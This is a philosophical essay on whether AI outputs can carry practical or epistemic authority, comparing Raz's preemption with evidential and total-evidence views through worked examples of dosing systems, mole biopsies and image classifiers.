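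Viehoff tries to avoid the problem by starting from the value of controlling what people do. He imagines a footballer in an amateur league who may play either as a brilliant individualist or as a cog in the machine. The player can be a cog only by letting the coach's instructions settle where he plays, even when he rightly thinks he would be more useful elsewhere. He need not choose this role and may change his mind, but while he plays as a cog, he ought to do as the coach says. Viehoff argues that because the coach's control is valuable, the player has a reason to help realise that value, and therefore a reason to follow her. He never infers that a power exists because it would be good if it did.

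Regan could accept most of this, since the player's reason comes from the value of playing that way. But it does count against treating the coach as a mere expert, because "Stay back" need not be a sign that the player would be most useful in defence. Similarly, if a cook thinks his fish would be better fried and the head chef tells him to poach it to suit the other dishes, the order need not be a sign that he is wrong about the fish.

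Hurd is more sceptical, treating consent as a kind of promise and a promise as only an expression of intention, which gives other people a basis for relying on the speaker. If they do rely on her and would suffer harm if she changed her mind, their reliance gives her a new reason to keep the promise. Suppose a doctor agrees to follow the dosing system and a pharmacist therefore prepares half doses overnight. If the doctor changes a dose in the morning for no good reason, a patient has to wait. On Hurd's account, the doctor's agreement gives her no reason to follow the system if nobody has relied on it. This fits Regan's view well, but most people would say that even then she owes the pharmacist at least a warning before she breaks the agreement.

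In *The Relational Conception of Practical Authority*, Adams argues that consent can create a duty where none existed, which is how employers usually come to have authority. Raz treated consent as secondary, since people should agree to defer only where deferring already makes sense. Adams thinks Raz went wrong by asking when it is reasonable to defer instead of who has the right to decide. But even on Adams's account, an employee's contract does not give the employer authority to order a murder.

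It is hard to see how anyone could consent to the authority of the dosing system itself. If a doctor signs an undertaking to give the displayed dose, she gives it to the hospital, and only the hospital can release her from it. Using the system is not an undertaking to follow it. Locke thought that people tacitly consent to a government by living under it and enjoying its benefits. Hurd replies that such conduct is at best a sign of consent, and that binding consent needs a signal, an act conventionally understood as expressing an intention to consent. Someone who has followed an AI's advice every day for a year has given signs of consent, but she has not agreed to follow it tomorrow.

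### When an institution adopts the output

Suppose now that the hospital requires its doctors to give whatever dose the system displays. Hurd's example of a red light suggests that "halve the dose" is then the hospital's directive, not the system's. Drivers must stop at a red light because the law requires it, not because the light has authority over them. The light only determines when they must stop. Similarly, the hospital orders its doctors to give the displayed dose, and the system supplies the number.

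A command seems to require someone who intends it, but nobody at the hospital meant this patient to have this dose. Adams addresses the same difficulty in ordinary offices. An official who stamps an order by accident may exercise authority without meaning to, because the institution's rules settle what counts as an order. On this view, authority belongs to the institution as a whole, which delegates it to officials. If an accidental order can carry the institution's authority, so can the output of a program that intends nothing.

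Once the hospital has adopted the system, the doctor has several new reasons to follow it. The adoption may itself be evidence. If the hospital tested the system on its own patients before requiring it, she has better grounds to trust it, but not if she learns that the managers just bought the cheapest one. Other people also plan around the displayed doses, as the pharmacist does.

Finally, the force of the rule itself depends on her job. Viehoff doubts that employees usually promise to obey. More often they promise to do a decent job, and in many lines of work an enterprising rule-breaker does that as well as a diligent team member. A hospital has better grounds than most employers for insisting that staff follow the rules, because a doctor who improvises puts patients at risk.

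An obvious mistake by the system affects these reasons differently. If it displays a baby's dose for a grown man, the message is no evidence about what he needs, and the doses the pharmacist has prepared count for very little against the danger to him. The doctor should give the right dose. She should also tell the hospital that she departed from its rule, a duty she would not have if she had merely ignored a program on her own phone. Regan can explain this duty by the hospital's need to know what its staff are doing, but it is owed to the hospital and does not depend on whether the output was accurate.

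The hospital takes on obligations too. According to Adams, an authority has to accept responsibility for what its subjects do on its orders, and someone who refuses this responsibility loses the standing to command, even if otherwise well placed to do so. On this account, a hospital that makes the system compulsory but leaves each doctor to answer alone for the system's errors would have no authority to require its use, though it could still offer the system as a reliable source of advice.

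Cyr, a Canadian law dean who applies Raz's theory to algorithms in government, sees a conflict between adoption and preemption. If a directive replaces the reasons behind it, the people subject to it are not supposed to check those reasons, and it would not matter that nobody can see how the system reached its result. But procedural fairness may entitle a person to an explanation of a decision about her. Regan's view fits that entitlement more easily, since someone who treats an output as evidence has reason to care how the system produced it.

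### Whether an AI can have authority of its own

The hospital's authority explains a good deal, but some AI outputs have no institution behind them. Under Raz's normal justification thesis, authority depends only on results, so any system with a better record than the doctor's would have authority over her. As Adams notes, critics object that this makes "reliable computers", personal trainers and cooking instructors into authorities. Raz later weakened this objection by treating an expert's instructions as reasons for belief.

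Another awkward consequence of a test that looks only at results is that a source can pass it by weakening its subjects' skills. Cyr includes the loss of skill among his arguments against the thesis. Suppose a system is right in 75 cases out of 100. At first it has no authority over the doctor who is right in 80. If she uses it anyway for some years and her own record falls to 70, it passes the test, although its advice is no better than before. This is harmless as a claim about evidence, because she now has more reason to defer to the system than to herself, but it seems perverse that the system could acquire a right to direct her this way.

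Other accounts require more than good results. Darwall, in *Authority and Second-Personal Reasons for Acting*, ties authority to claims and demands that one party can address to another. Adams sets out four conditions for one person to have authority over another:

- The subject already has a duty weighty enough to override her right to decide for herself.
- She is more likely to fulfil it by following the other person than by following her own judgment.
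- The other person understands that she has authority and accepts the responsibility.
- The other person is competent, and committed to the right reasons, to a degree that matches how vulnerable the subject becomes by deferring.

A dosing system can meet the first two, since the doctor has a duty to her patient and does better by following the display. It can't meet the third in any ordinary sense. It is doubtful that the system is committed to the right reasons, although Adams allows that an institution's commitment may consist in its design and its arrangements for accountability rather than in anyone's personal virtues. Perhaps a defender of AI authority could say something similar about a well-supervised system, though the commitment would then belong largely to the supervisors. Himma's *The Nature of Authority* restricts authority more directly, to directives from personal and rationally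 competent beings.

To support the demand for more than good results, Adams imagines a walker and his doctor friend who find badly injured hikers far from help. The walker must do as his friend says, because lives are at stake and she is a well-meaning expert. Suppose he is without her but carries a good medical program that works offline. He should follow it just as closely. If he ignores it and a hiker dies, he has wronged the hiker. If he ignores the doctor instead, he has also disregarded someone who took responsibility for directing him.

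Adams makes the corresponding point about a government that fails the acceptance condition. Its citizens may still have to follow its rules on storing dangerous chemicals, because the rules are a good guide to what counts as safe storage. A source that lacks the standing to command can still provide evidence about what to do, which is very nearly all that Regan thought authority amounted to outside coordination.

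Viehoff's account of authority as control would make it easier for an AI to have authority. He thinks an infant princess can have authority over an old servant although she has no idea what a duty is. In another case, which he takes from David Estlund, a dictator kills ten innocent people whenever his ministers disobey his small child. The child's orders control what the ministers ought to do, so the child has authority over them in Viehoff's sense, but the arrangement is morally objectionable and therefore illegitimate. If authority requires neither understanding nor legitimacy, an AI could have authority wherever its control over people's actions is valuable and they have sufficient reason to go along with it. A system that redirects a city's ambulances from minute to minute might qualify, because a driver who makes his own choice, even a sensible one, may leave a district uncovered.

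The disagreement between Viehoff and Adams is partly about a word. Both could accept that the ambulance driver should go where the system sends him and that he would not wrong the system by refusing. He would wrong patients, and probably his employer. Nothing in Viehoff's account gives the system a claim to obedience.

Most of the losses that Raz's defenders list therefore don't matter here. If a source has no right to rule, nobody wrongs it by ignoring it or by departing from an output known to be mistaken, and indicator-rules can already end deliberation. The remaining loss is the power to settle a dispute.

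Viehoff points out that two friends who find treasure and disagree about how to share it can benefit from an impartial third party, even if she decides on what one of them would have done anyway. An AI could settle the question, and so could a coin toss. A coin has no expertise and no right to rule, but friends who agree to abide by the toss are bound to each other by the result. If they treat the AI's answer only as evidence, they may go on disagreeing, as the neighbours did about the wall. They also need to agree to follow the answer, because that agreement is what binds them.

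### Power over people who have nothing to weigh

An AI can also control what people do without having any authority over them. *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar 2024) uses its title for computer systems that people use to exercise power over others, by largely determining what those others may know, what they may have and what options are open to them. When a system only applies rules its owners wrote, the owners have the power. But Lazar thinks the system itself may have the power if its behaviour comes from its own learning and it works too fast and too widely for its deployers to control it effectively. He regards conversational models such as ChatGPT and Claude as fairly clear cases.

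Lazar holds that people with power must use it for justified ends, by proper procedures, and with the authority to do so. He illustrates the last requirement with contact tracing during the COVID-19 pandemic. Phone apps promised to help most if health officials could combine them with manual tracing, though this would reduce privacy somewhat. The apps worked well only through a protocol that Google and Apple had developed, and the companies chose a design that manual tracers could not use. Lazar argues that this decision belonged to the health authorities of democratic countries, even if the companies balanced privacy against public health correctly. Judging the decision only by its results would miss this objection.

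Treating outputs as evidence does not dispose of it either. Someone who asks an AI assistant about vaccines and weighs the answer sensibly is still weighing what the assistant selected. The effect on her may be slight, but Lazar points out that slight effects add up. In an evenly split electorate of a million, changing the mind of one voter in every 200 on one side moves 2,500 votes and produces a majority of 5,000, even if each of those voters gave the output only a little weight.

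Some systems restrict what people can do without giving them anything to weigh. Lazar describes contracts under which a leased car stops working when the driver misses a payment, and a virtual world in which avatars cannot come within four feet of each other. The legal scholar Roger Brownsword calls making unwanted behaviour impossible "technological management". Automatic enforcement also changes people's reasons without giving them evidence or an order. If a company collects a £200 late fee from one late payer in four, paying late costs £50 on average. If software collects it every time, paying late costs £200, so the debtor has a much stronger reason to pay on time.

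Regan's theory is about how a person should respond to a directive, so it offers little guidance in these cases. Suppose the hospital connects the dosing system to a pump that delivers the drug. The system is as accurate as before, and its record of 95 right doses in 100 is still evidence for the managers who decide whether to install the pump. But the doctor no longer has an output to trust or doubt. That leaves Lazar's questions about who may set up such a system and who is accountable to the five patients in 100 who get the wrong dose.

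In an intermediate arrangement, the pump might show the dose and start after 30 seconds unless the doctor stops it. She then has a message to weigh, but she can't weigh it properly if she needs six minutes to work out a dose. She may notice a mistyped body weight in that time, but she will not find a mistake about the patient's kidneys.

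## Treating AI outputs as evidence in deliberation

A doctor with 30 seconds before the pump starts can do little with the dose on the screen. With more time, she can consider what it gives her reason to believe about her patient. On Regan's view, such evidence is most of what the display offers. But the dispute about reasons for action also arises for belief, since philosophers disagree about whether someone who learns an expert's opinion should combine it with her own reasons for belief or set those reasons aside.

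### Preemption over belief

Linda Zagzebski's *Epistemic Authority* (2012) extends Raz's account of authority to belief. For Zagzebski, an epistemic authority is someone whom a conscientious person will let "stand in for" her in trying to find the truth about some subject. Learning what such an authority believes gives her a reason to believe the same thing, and this reason replaces her other reasons on the question. Philosophers call this view preemptionism. Suppose a birdwatcher takes a distant hawk for a buzzard because of its tail, but an ornithologist beside her thinks it is a kite. On Zagzebski's view, the birdwatcher should believe it is a kite because the ornithologist does, and she should give no weight to what she saw of the tail.

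Raz came to accept that expertise alone gives people only reasons for belief, but he still thought that those reasons replace others. *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power* (McMyler 2014) quotes a 2009 passage in which Raz says that people benefit from an expert only if they let the advice preempt their own assessment of the evidence.

The main argument for preemptionism is about track records. If the dosing system is right in 95 cases out of 100 and the doctor in 80, she will be right more often by always taking the system's answer than by any compromise that sometimes follows her own. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, finds this argument in Raz and Zagzebski and grants that it is very appealing, especially for someone who has no view of her own or whose reasons conflict.

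The argument shows less than preemptionists claim. With two possible doses and independent errors, as before, the doctor should prefer the system's dose to her own even when they disagree, as a preemptionist would advise, but she should then be only 83 per cent sure of it. They agree in 77 cases out of 100, and the system is right in 76 of those, so when they agree she should be almost 99 per cent sure. If the drug is so dangerous that she wants to be at least 90 per cent sure, she should order another blood test in the 23 cases of disagreement. A doctor who ignored her own answer would be 95 per cent sure about every patient and would never order the test.

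McMyler doubts that Raz's ideas apply to belief. In Raz's sense, a person exercises a normative power only by performing a kind of act that people generally perform in order to change what someone has reason to do. A gardener who copies his neighbour's methods isn't obeying her, because she hasn't told him to do anything. People don't hold beliefs in order to give other people reasons, so McMyler concludes that a belief can't be an exercise of authority. He thinks testimony may qualify, because telling someone something is an act.

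His other doubt affects testimony too. Raz's preemptive reasons concern which reasons to act on, and McMyler doesn't see what the equivalent would be for belief. This is a real difficulty. Colin, the father choosing a school, may have a reason to ignore his own interests because he promised to, but he can't stop a piece of evidence from bearing on the truth by promising to ignore it. If the birdwatcher should disregard the tail, it must be because the tail is poor evidence once she knows what the ornithologist thinks.

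### Objections to preemption and a defence of it

Christoph Jäger objects that preemptionism gives bad results when a person already agrees with the authority. In *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016), he considers cases in which the two hold the same belief, perhaps even for the same reasons, and cases in which both lean the same way with different degrees of confidence. Suppose a doctor initially thinks two doses equally likely to be right, and her examination makes her 95 per cent sure of the half dose. An AI system, working only from a blood sample, then gives the half dose a 90 per cent chance of being right. A preemptionist would have her lower her confidence to 90 per cent, even though the system supports her view. If the two sources err independently, she should instead be more than 99 per cent sure.

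Lange reports a related objection, which he credits to Jäger and Katherine Dormandy among others. Someone who bases a belief only on an authority's word detaches it from the good reasons she already had, which looks like a step backwards. If the ornithologist later admits that he was looking at a different bird, a birdwatcher who kept her own reasons still has some support for her belief. Preemptionists can reply that she only set her reasons aside and can take them up again. This is a fair answer about the impostor or the muddled expert, but it doesn't restore the extra confidence she was entitled to in the meantime.

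Jennifer Lackey worries more about bad authorities. Her 2016 paper, *To Preempt or Not to Preempt*, took up the dispute between Zagzebski and one of her critics, Sarah Wright. In later work, as Lange reports, Lackey objected that preemption can entrench people in irrational or corrupt communities. For example, a healer might teach his followers that a high fever is a sign of recovery. Each child who got worse would be evidence against him, but his followers would have set aside their own evidence about fevers. Zagzebski's test for trusting an authority may not help them. It depends on whether a person conscientiously judges that the authority's belief is more likely to survive her own reflection than one she works out for herself, and a follower trained from childhood may reflect at length without coming to doubt the healer's teaching.

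The most promising defence of preemptionism, which Constantin and Grundmann give in *Epistemic Authority*, appeals to undercutting defeat rather than a special kind of reason. An undercutting defeater weakens the link between evidence and a conclusion without being evidence for the opposite. For example, learning that red lamps are lighting a wall undercuts the evidence that the wall is red, although it may still be red. Constantin and Grundmann argue that learning what an authority believes typically gives a layperson good reason to think that the belief comes from a better evaluation of the layperson's own evidence, so she should stop relying on that evidence directly.

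This answers McMyler's second doubt, since the birdwatcher's evidence loses its force in an ordinary way. But the argument works only where the authority has evaluated the layperson's evidence. An ornithologist with a better telescope has probably seen the hawk's tail, but he hasn't seen the nest that the birdwatcher found an hour ago, so his opinion doesn't undercut that evidence. The blood sample and the examination in the reply to Jäger are separate in the same way. So Constantin and Grundmann's argument supports preemption in roughly the cases where a verdict would screen off the layperson's evidence anyway.

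Grundmann (2021), in *Preemptive Authority*, considers expert judgments that strike laypeople as outrageous. He holds that people shouldn't use their own reasons from within a subject against an expert in it. They therefore can't reject a judgment merely because it is outrageous, and he points out that some outrageous judgments are true. He argues that preemptionists can still let laypeople reject others, most naturally for reasons that need no expertise. Suppose the dosing system displays a baby's dose for a grown man and gives his weight as 7 kilograms. The doctor's knowledge of how much adults need is a medical reason to reject the dose, while the wrong weight is a clerical mistake that anyone could spot. Someone who follows Grundmann can therefore reject the dose because of the wrong weight, though a doctor would find it odd to need that reason when she already knows how much adults need.

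### Whether an AI can be an epistemic authority

Lange uses Jäger's definition of epistemic authority. Someone is an epistemic authority for another person on a subject if she is in a much better position there than he is, she is able and prepared to help him reach his goals, such as having true beliefs, and he rightly believes that she is. The philosopher Rico Hauswald asked in 2025 whether an AI system could be an artificial epistemic authority. Lange agrees with him that some can, at least if authority depends on reliability and a better position and not on having beliefs or meaning to communicate them. He notes that some systems already give information and advice as experts do, and that some surpass human experts in narrow areas. Users often can't follow a system's reasoning, but patients often can't follow a doctor's either.

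Others reject the idea. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that AI systems cannot have genuine epistemic expertise, against scholars who would oblige people to rely on highly accurate systems. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, replies to Hauswald about large language models, the models behind chatbots. He argues, among other things, that if they can't take responsibility for what they produce, they can't be epistemic authorities. A Virginia Tech thesis, *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, criticises revising concepts to suit AI. For instance, philosophers usually define testimony as requiring an intention to communicate, which present systems probably lack. The thesis argues that loosening the definition does little to settle the important questions.

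Someone who treats outputs as evidence has little need to settle whether an AI system is an epistemic authority. Zagzebski allowed that an object or even a strategy could be one, and an output can raise the probability that a patient needs the half dose whether or not the system believes anything. Mizrahi's point about responsibility still matters indirectly. A pharmacist who could lose her licence for careless advice has a motive to be careful, and that is some evidence that she has been. A chatbot faces no such penalty, so its user needs other grounds for trust, such as independent tests or a company that must pay for mistakes.

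An AI system may also have an expert's ability to help people find the truth without being what Jäger calls "prepared" to help them, because its owner has set it up to keep them watching or buying.

### Lange's conditions for deferring

Lange distinguishes two views about how people should respond to an AI system they recognise as an epistemic authority. On AI preemptionism, the system's output replaces their own reasons for and against the belief in question. On total evidence AI deference, the output is a contributory reason, which they combine with their own. The second view is the AI version of the total evidence view that Jäger, Lackey and Dormandy favour for human experts.

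Lange prefers the total evidence view because he thinks that the familiar objections to preemption are worse for AI. Users who know that a system has an excellent general record may assume that it has already considered whatever they know. Systems that select what people see can shape their beliefs without their noticing, and show none of the hesitation that might reveal a human expert's doubt. Many systems also provide a verdict without reasons, so a doctor who sets aside her own reasoning has nothing to replace it. These complaints fit some systems better than others. Doubt is clear from a displayed probability of "60 per cent", and a chatbot will supply reasons on request, though they may not be what produced its answer.

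Lange then gives a rule. A user should withhold deference, or reconsider it, if any of four conditions holds:

- The question lies outside the domain for which someone has validated the system.
- There is evidence that the system has a systematic bias or makes recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable authority, human or artificial, disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

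Otherwise, the user defers.

That last clause fits poorly with the name "total evidence". Suppose a doctor finds that her patient's ankles are normal, knows that the system already had this information, and sees no sign of the other three conditions. Under Lange's rule she defers, and her finding plays no part in her conclusion. A preemptionist would give her the same advice. Lange says that his kind of deference differs because it is conditional, but Constantin and Grundmann's is also conditional, since it depends on the authority having evaluated the layperson's evidence. Lange's rule is closest to one of Regan's indicator-rules, since the user follows the output without weighing it until she notices something that makes it a poor guide.

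This may be better advice than weighing every output, but it is different advice. Lange's list includes the doctor's own disagreement with the system only if she counts as comparably reliable. Otherwise, in the 23 cases out of 100 in which they disagree, she would defer and do nothing more. A doctor who combined her answer with the system's would be 83 per cent sure that the system was right and might order the blood test. Lange could fix this by adding a fifth condition for disagreements when the stakes are high.

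His conditions also leave open what to do once one of them holds, and the right response varies. Suppose two systems, each right in 95 cases out of 100 and with independent errors, display different doses. Their outputs cancel out, so the doctor should follow her own judgment, which is right in 80 cases out of 100 and should never have overturned either system alone. She can then be 80 per cent sure of her choice. If she instead learns that nobody has tested one of the systems on children, and her patient is a child, she should give that system's output little weight or none. Lange suggests entering any reasons the system missed and asking again, or weighing those reasons against the output.

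On the best reading of Regan's account, people follow AI outputs in ordinary cases and weigh them in unusual ones. This is sensible, provided people can tell which kind of case they are in.

### What to ask about an output

Someone who treats an output purely as evidence has to estimate how strong that evidence is, and a general success rate isn't enough to do that. In *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*, Dina Babushkina imagines a person who will adopt an animal if it is a dog but can't see it. An AI system examines a photograph and reports how likely the animal is to be a dog. The system has a high advertised success rate, but every wolf in its training photographs stood in snow, so it identifies wolves by the snow behind them.

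Suppose developers test a classifier that labels an animal a wolf whenever the photograph shows snow. They use photographs of 500 wolves in snow and 500 dogs, 20 of which are also in snow, and it sorts 980 of the 1,000 correctly. An animal shelter then uses it on photographs taken indoors, and it labels every animal a dog. If one in 20 animals at the shelter is a wolf, a user who reads the output should still think there is a one in 20 chance that hers is a wolf. The 98 per cent success rate was accurate only for photographs like those in the test. She needs the system's record on cases like her own, and if nobody has compiled one, she should treat the output as weak evidence.

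Babushkina concludes that responsible decision-making with AI includes an obligation to evaluate one's reasons. She stresses that a decision, unlike an action, leaves a person free to change her mind when new evidence comes in.

The user also has to find out what information the system had, because this determines whether her own findings add anything, as the example of the swollen ankles showed. A dosing system may have a list of inputs, but a chatbot often has little more than what she typed. If a woman asks whether she can safely take two medicines together and doesn't mention that she is pregnant, she may get an answer that is right for someone who isn't pregnant but wrong for her. Lange's worry about overrated systems applies here, since a user impressed by a chatbot's general knowledge may forget how little information it has about her.

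That leads her to ask whether she has relevant information that the system lacked. Sometimes she can supply it and ask again, as the pregnant woman can. In other cases the missing information is a preference. Whether to halve the dose depends on how bad a longer illness would be compared with the side effects of the full dose, and a singer with a concert on Friday may weigh these differently from most patients. The system's output could then be poor evidence about what she ought to do, even if it is excellent evidence about her kidneys.

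How sure the user needs to be depends on the stakes. Suppose that taking home a wolf would be 100 times as bad as turning away a dog. The user should then adopt the animal only if the chance that it is a wolf is below about 1 per cent. A trustworthy output of "97 per cent dog" wouldn't be enough to justify adopting it, though it would be enough for captioning a photo in an album. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, mentions a similar example from the philosopher Michael Bratman, in which someone believes that a very tall ladder is stable but refuses to act on that belief until he has checked it, because so much depends on his being right.

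The stakes also determine how much effort the questions deserve. Nobody needs to investigate a chatbot's record before following its advice on how long to boil an egg. But someone thinking of adopting an animal that may be a wolf should probably skip most of the questions and ask a vet.

### Recognising a source better than oneself

Most of these questions assume that people can tell how good a source is, although they consult it for knowledge they lack. Hurd compares this to looking up a spelling in a dictionary. People manage it by trial and error, even though it seems they would need to know the spelling already to find the word.

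Hurd adds that institutions can make up for bad motives. In an adversarial trial, each lawyer wants to win, but the rules lead to roughly the result that someone who cared only about the truth would reach. An AI user can do something similar by asking a rival company's system to find fault with an answer. The rival system's agreement is weaker evidence if both systems had the same training material, since they may then make the same mistakes.

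Judging a source by how often it agrees with one's own view is natural but unreliable. Suppose the doctor, who is right in 80 cases out of 100, rates dosing systems this way. A perfect system would agree with her in 80 cases, and the system that is right in 95 would agree with her in 77. A program that guessed her opinion and repeated it back would agree with her in all 100, so she would rate it above both of the others even though it is worthless.

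Checking results is better. Anyone can find out whether a rain forecast came true, but it is harder to verify which of two doses was right, since many patients recover on either. Some tests need no knowledge of the subject. Lange cites a 2023 finding by Pezeshkpour and Hruschka that language models' answers to multiple-choice questions could change with the order of the options. A user can reverse the options and ask again, and if the answer changes, she knows not to rely on it.

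Raz has a version of this problem, because he held that nobody can be a legitimate authority unless its subjects can know that it is. Placani doubts that they can, for three reasons:

- Raz's normal justification thesis shows at most that people do well to act as if someone had authority, which isn't a reason to believe that she has it.
- Raz also requires that getting a matter right should be more important than deciding it for oneself, and he admits that there may be no way to compare the two.
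- Raz never fully explains the "right reason" that authorities are supposed to help people follow, so subjects can't easily check whether an authority has helped.

The first point is a much bigger problem for Raz than for Regan. Someone who follows an indicator-rule needs only to believe that following it works, and Regan never claimed that this makes the directive more than an indicator. The second point matters to anyone considering whether to hand over a decision, but less to someone who uses outputs as evidence. She still makes the decision herself, though she may lose some of the satisfaction of working things out.

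The third point affects everyone. Placani illustrates Raz's theory with a yacht club whose board bans inflatable toys from the marina. A member may never learn whether the marina would have been worse without the ban. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave her job sees only how the choice she makes turns out. Without a record of results, she can't tell how reliable the advice is, so she can't give it a definite weight.

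A user who simply defers still faces these problems, because he has to choose a source to defer to. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) draws attention to the tension between using evidence to identify an authority and then believing it on its authority. Lange's rule doesn't remove the difficulty, since it applies only to systems that the user already recognises as authorities. Mistakes at this stage matter more for the user who defers. If he overrates a system, he adopts every error it makes, while a user who keeps comparing outputs with what she knows has some chance of noticing her mistake.

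### Opacity

Neither user can see how most systems produce their outputs. Placani explains that Raz calls a reason opaque when stating it in full doesn't reveal why the action is worth doing. The yacht club's rule is opaque in this sense, and so is "halve the dose". On the evidential view, opacity isn't a defect in itself. The noise of a smoke alarm doesn't show what is bad about a fire, but it is still excellent evidence of one. Lange cites a similar argument by Durán and Jongsma that trust in medical AI depends on the reliability of its outputs and doesn't necessarily require transparency.

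Opacity is harmful when it hides facts that bear on reliability. A BCSE user needs to know about the snow, but she doesn't need to understand the calculation. To combine the output with her own observations, she also needs to know the inputs. A user who always defers doesn't use his own observations, so he can do without this information. But he still depends on someone else having found out about the snow, which an opaque system makes harder.

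### Losing the skill to spot errors

Noticing that a system has gone outside its domain or missed something takes some of the knowledge people consult it for. Lange thinks his account helps experts keep this knowledge because it requires them to watch for the four conditions. But experts can watch for exceptions without getting much practice. If the conditions hold for 3 patients in 100, a doctor who follows Lange's rule may work out very few doses herself, so the rule does little to preserve the skill it relies on.

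The loss would also be hard to notice, because a doctor who follows the display will be right in 95 cases out of 100 no matter how much her own ability has declined. Lange cites Messeri and Crockett on "illusions of understanding", in which experts believe they still have expertise that has passed to the machine.

One remedy is for the doctor to work out some doses before she looks at the screen. If she sees 30 patients a day and each dose takes six minutes to work out, doing this for three of them takes 18 minutes. She gets practice and a record of how often she and the system disagree. She could still give the displayed dose every time, since Raz also allows people subject to an authority to form their own judgments as long as they don't act on them.

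A user who always defers to the system will probably lose the skill faster, but he never relied on it to correct the system. He will miss it when the system is down or when the hospital asks its doctors whether the new version is worse. People who want to defer with exceptions, including Regan's rule-followers, need the skill every day, because they have to notice a mistake before they can make an exception for it.

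### Outputs that persuade whether or not they are true

Laypeople often judge an expert by how good her arguments sound, which works tolerably well if bad conclusions are harder to argue for than good ones. This method may work less well with AI systems if they can argue equally well for any answer. Lange warns that AI can reinforce irrational beliefs under a "veneer of objectivity" that is hard to remove.

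Suppose a chatbot answers four questions out of five correctly, and its arguments convince nine readers out of ten whether the answer is right or wrong. Finding an argument convincing then gives a reader no evidence that the answer is right, because she would have been just as likely to be convinced if it were wrong. She should be 80 per cent sure of the answer, as if she had read it without the argument. If she treats the argument's persuasiveness as further evidence, she will be too confident. The argument may still help her if she knows the subject well enough to check the steps, but then she is relying on her own judgment of them and not on how convincing they sound.

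This is the one difficulty that is worse for people who weigh outputs than for people who defer to them. A user who knows the chatbot's record and reads only its answers will be 80 per cent sure, which is about right, because the arguments can mislead him only if he reads them. But the system may have persuaded him to trust it in the first place, and he will then have no occasion to reconsider. Lackey's worry about followers of a bad authority fully applies to him.

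A user who wants to weigh a chatbot's outputs properly can rely on its track record and check its arguments. She can also ask it to argue for the opposite answer. If both cases convince her equally, its eloquence doesn't show which answer is right, and she should go back to asking how often it is right about questions like hers.

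## Whether weighing better advice does worse than following it

The track-record argument that Raz and Zagzebski gave for preemption also raises a practical problem for treating AI outputs as evidence. If a source is right much more often than its user, the user may make more mistakes by weighing its answers than by following them.

### What an override costs

A GP has to decide which of her patients' moles need a biopsy. She is right about 70 moles in 100, and an AI system that examines photographs is right about 90. If their mistakes are independent, both are right about 63 moles and both are wrong about 3. They disagree about the other 34, and the system is right about 27 of those.

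She would be right about 90 moles if she always accepted the system's answer. If she instead overrides it in a random half of their disagreements, she loses 13.5 right answers and gains 3.5 on average. That leaves her with 80, which is better than she would do alone but 10 fewer than she could have had with no effort.

Her overrides need not be random. If she keeps the answers they agree on, her score is the system's 90, plus one for each mistake she corrects, minus one for each right answer she overturns. If she corrects 4 of the 7 mistakes she could correct and overturns 1 right answer, she reaches 93. So weighing does better than following only if she can tell which disagreements she is right about.

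This is hard because the system's right answers outnumber its correctable mistakes by 27 to 7. Suppose she overrides the system whenever a patient says that a mole has changed, which a single photograph can't show. This helps only if patients say so more than 3.9 times (27 ÷ 7) as often about the 7 moles as about the 27. The table gives the same calculation for worse and better systems, still with a GP who is right about 70 moles in 100.

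| Moles the system gets right, per 100 | Disagreements | System right in | How many times as common a sign must be among the system's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 38 | 24 | 1.7 |
| 90 | 34 | 27 | 3.9 |
| 99 | 30.4 | 29.7 | 42 |

Some signs pass even the last test. For example, when a grown man's weight is recorded as 7 kilograms, the dose is almost never correct. A vague feeling that an answer is wrong probably doesn't pass, and a feeling that was worth acting on with an older system may not be with its replacement.

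Assuming that their mistakes are independent also favours the GP. If the system mostly goes wrong on moles that fool GPs as well, she might be right about only 2 of its 10 mistakes, while it is right about 22 of hers. Overriding it in a randomly chosen disagreement would then help one time in 12.

Raz considered a compromise between following an authority and weighing what it says. A subject might treat the authority's reasons as 20 per cent stronger than they seem to her, and depart from a directive only if she still disagrees. Quigley (2023), in *Against Deference to Authority*, quotes Raz's answer that her rate of mistakes falls to the authority's where she ends up agreeing with it but stays as high as before where she still disagrees, so she would do better to follow the authority in those cases too. Raz assumes that she has no other relevant information. Quigley finds this odd, because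 having extra information is what would leave someone confident in her own view after giving the authority's reasons that added weight.

The arithmetic supports Quigley. Suppose the GP feels certain about 30 of the 100 moles, and overrides the system only on those. If she is no more accurate when she feels certain, she is right about 21 of the 30, and her total falls to 84. But if she is right about 29 of the 30, her total rises to 92, even though she would still be right about only 70 of the 100 by herself. Raz's claim that her rate of mistakes stays the same is true only in the first case.

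Quigley suggests that a person might disobey only when she is more than 75 per cent sure, instead of 51. The right threshold depends on the adviser. Suppose a GP is 75 per cent sure that a mole is harmless before she sees the system's recommendation, and the system recommends a biopsy. Her odds of 3:1 combine with odds of 9:1 the other way, so she should then be only 25 per cent sure. She would have to start above 90 per cent to be right to override the system. If her 75 per cent already takes the system's record into account, overriding it is probably right, and the high threshold just leaves a margin for bias.

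### A habit of compliance

Quigley argues more broadly that Raz's own standard counts against exclusionary reasons. His main cases involve non-experts who can see that a directive is doubtful. In one, a government facing a pandemic divides its territory into districts and restricts travel between them. Someone has a sick relative a few streets away, just across a boundary. She has no expertise in epidemics, and the policy as a whole is sensible. But officials had to draw the line somewhere, and it is hard to believe that they knew anything about those few streets that would be a reason against her visit.

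In a real case from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the CDC, the American public health agency, recommended masks for medical workers and infected people but not for the general public. Quigley points out that this made no sense as advice about what protects people, and that a worry about mask supplies explained it better. Anyone could notice this, and a sociologist without medical credentials did so in a newspaper article in March 2020.

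Quigley calls what these people have "accidental expertise". Raz allows for ordinary expertise, so a pharmacologist need not defer to the law about which drugs are safe. But people can't list in advance the occasions when they will happen to know something the authority didn't.

Quigley accepts that people may disregard clear mistakes, but he says that many mistakes are neither obvious nor undetectable. He calls a directive suspicious if it is troubling enough that a person wants to find out more. If she isn't allowed to act on what she finds, she will knowingly make mistakes she could have avoided. If she is allowed to, she is deciding every important case on all the reasons she has, and exclusion applies only to cases she would never have thought about.

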